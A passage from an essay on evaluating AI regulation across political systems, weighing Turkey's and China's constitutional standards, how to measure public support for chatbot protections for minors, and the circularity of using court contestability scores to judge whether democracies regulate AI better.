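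Critics can avoid part of this disagreement by holding governments to standards those governments have already accepted. Turkey's Constitutional Court set the limits that lower judges ignored in the 1,388 decisions, so it would be odd to say that a Turkish editor who asks for a reasoned decision is appealing to a foreign value. The argument is weaker for China. Its constitution gives citizens the right to criticise officials, but it also establishes the leadership of the Communist Party, and no independent court decides which takes precedence.

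Public acceptance also matters, but it is hard to measure in countries where people are afraid to object. Many Chinese parents probably want strict limits on chatbots, as many Australian parents want limits on social media. Surveys can measure support for a specific protection, such as the ban on virtual partners for minors, more reliably than support for censorship, because criticising such a protection is less dangerous.

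The tests have the circularity problem too. Courts that rule against the government are much more common in democracies, so a score that includes contestability will tend to favour democracies. Researchers who want to know whether democracies regulate AI better should therefore measure success by the change in harm, without these scores. They can then treat contestability as a possible cause of that change. If dependence on chatbots fell just as much under rules that nobody could challenge in court, there would be less reason to think that contestability makes regulation work better, though it would still matter for people's rights.
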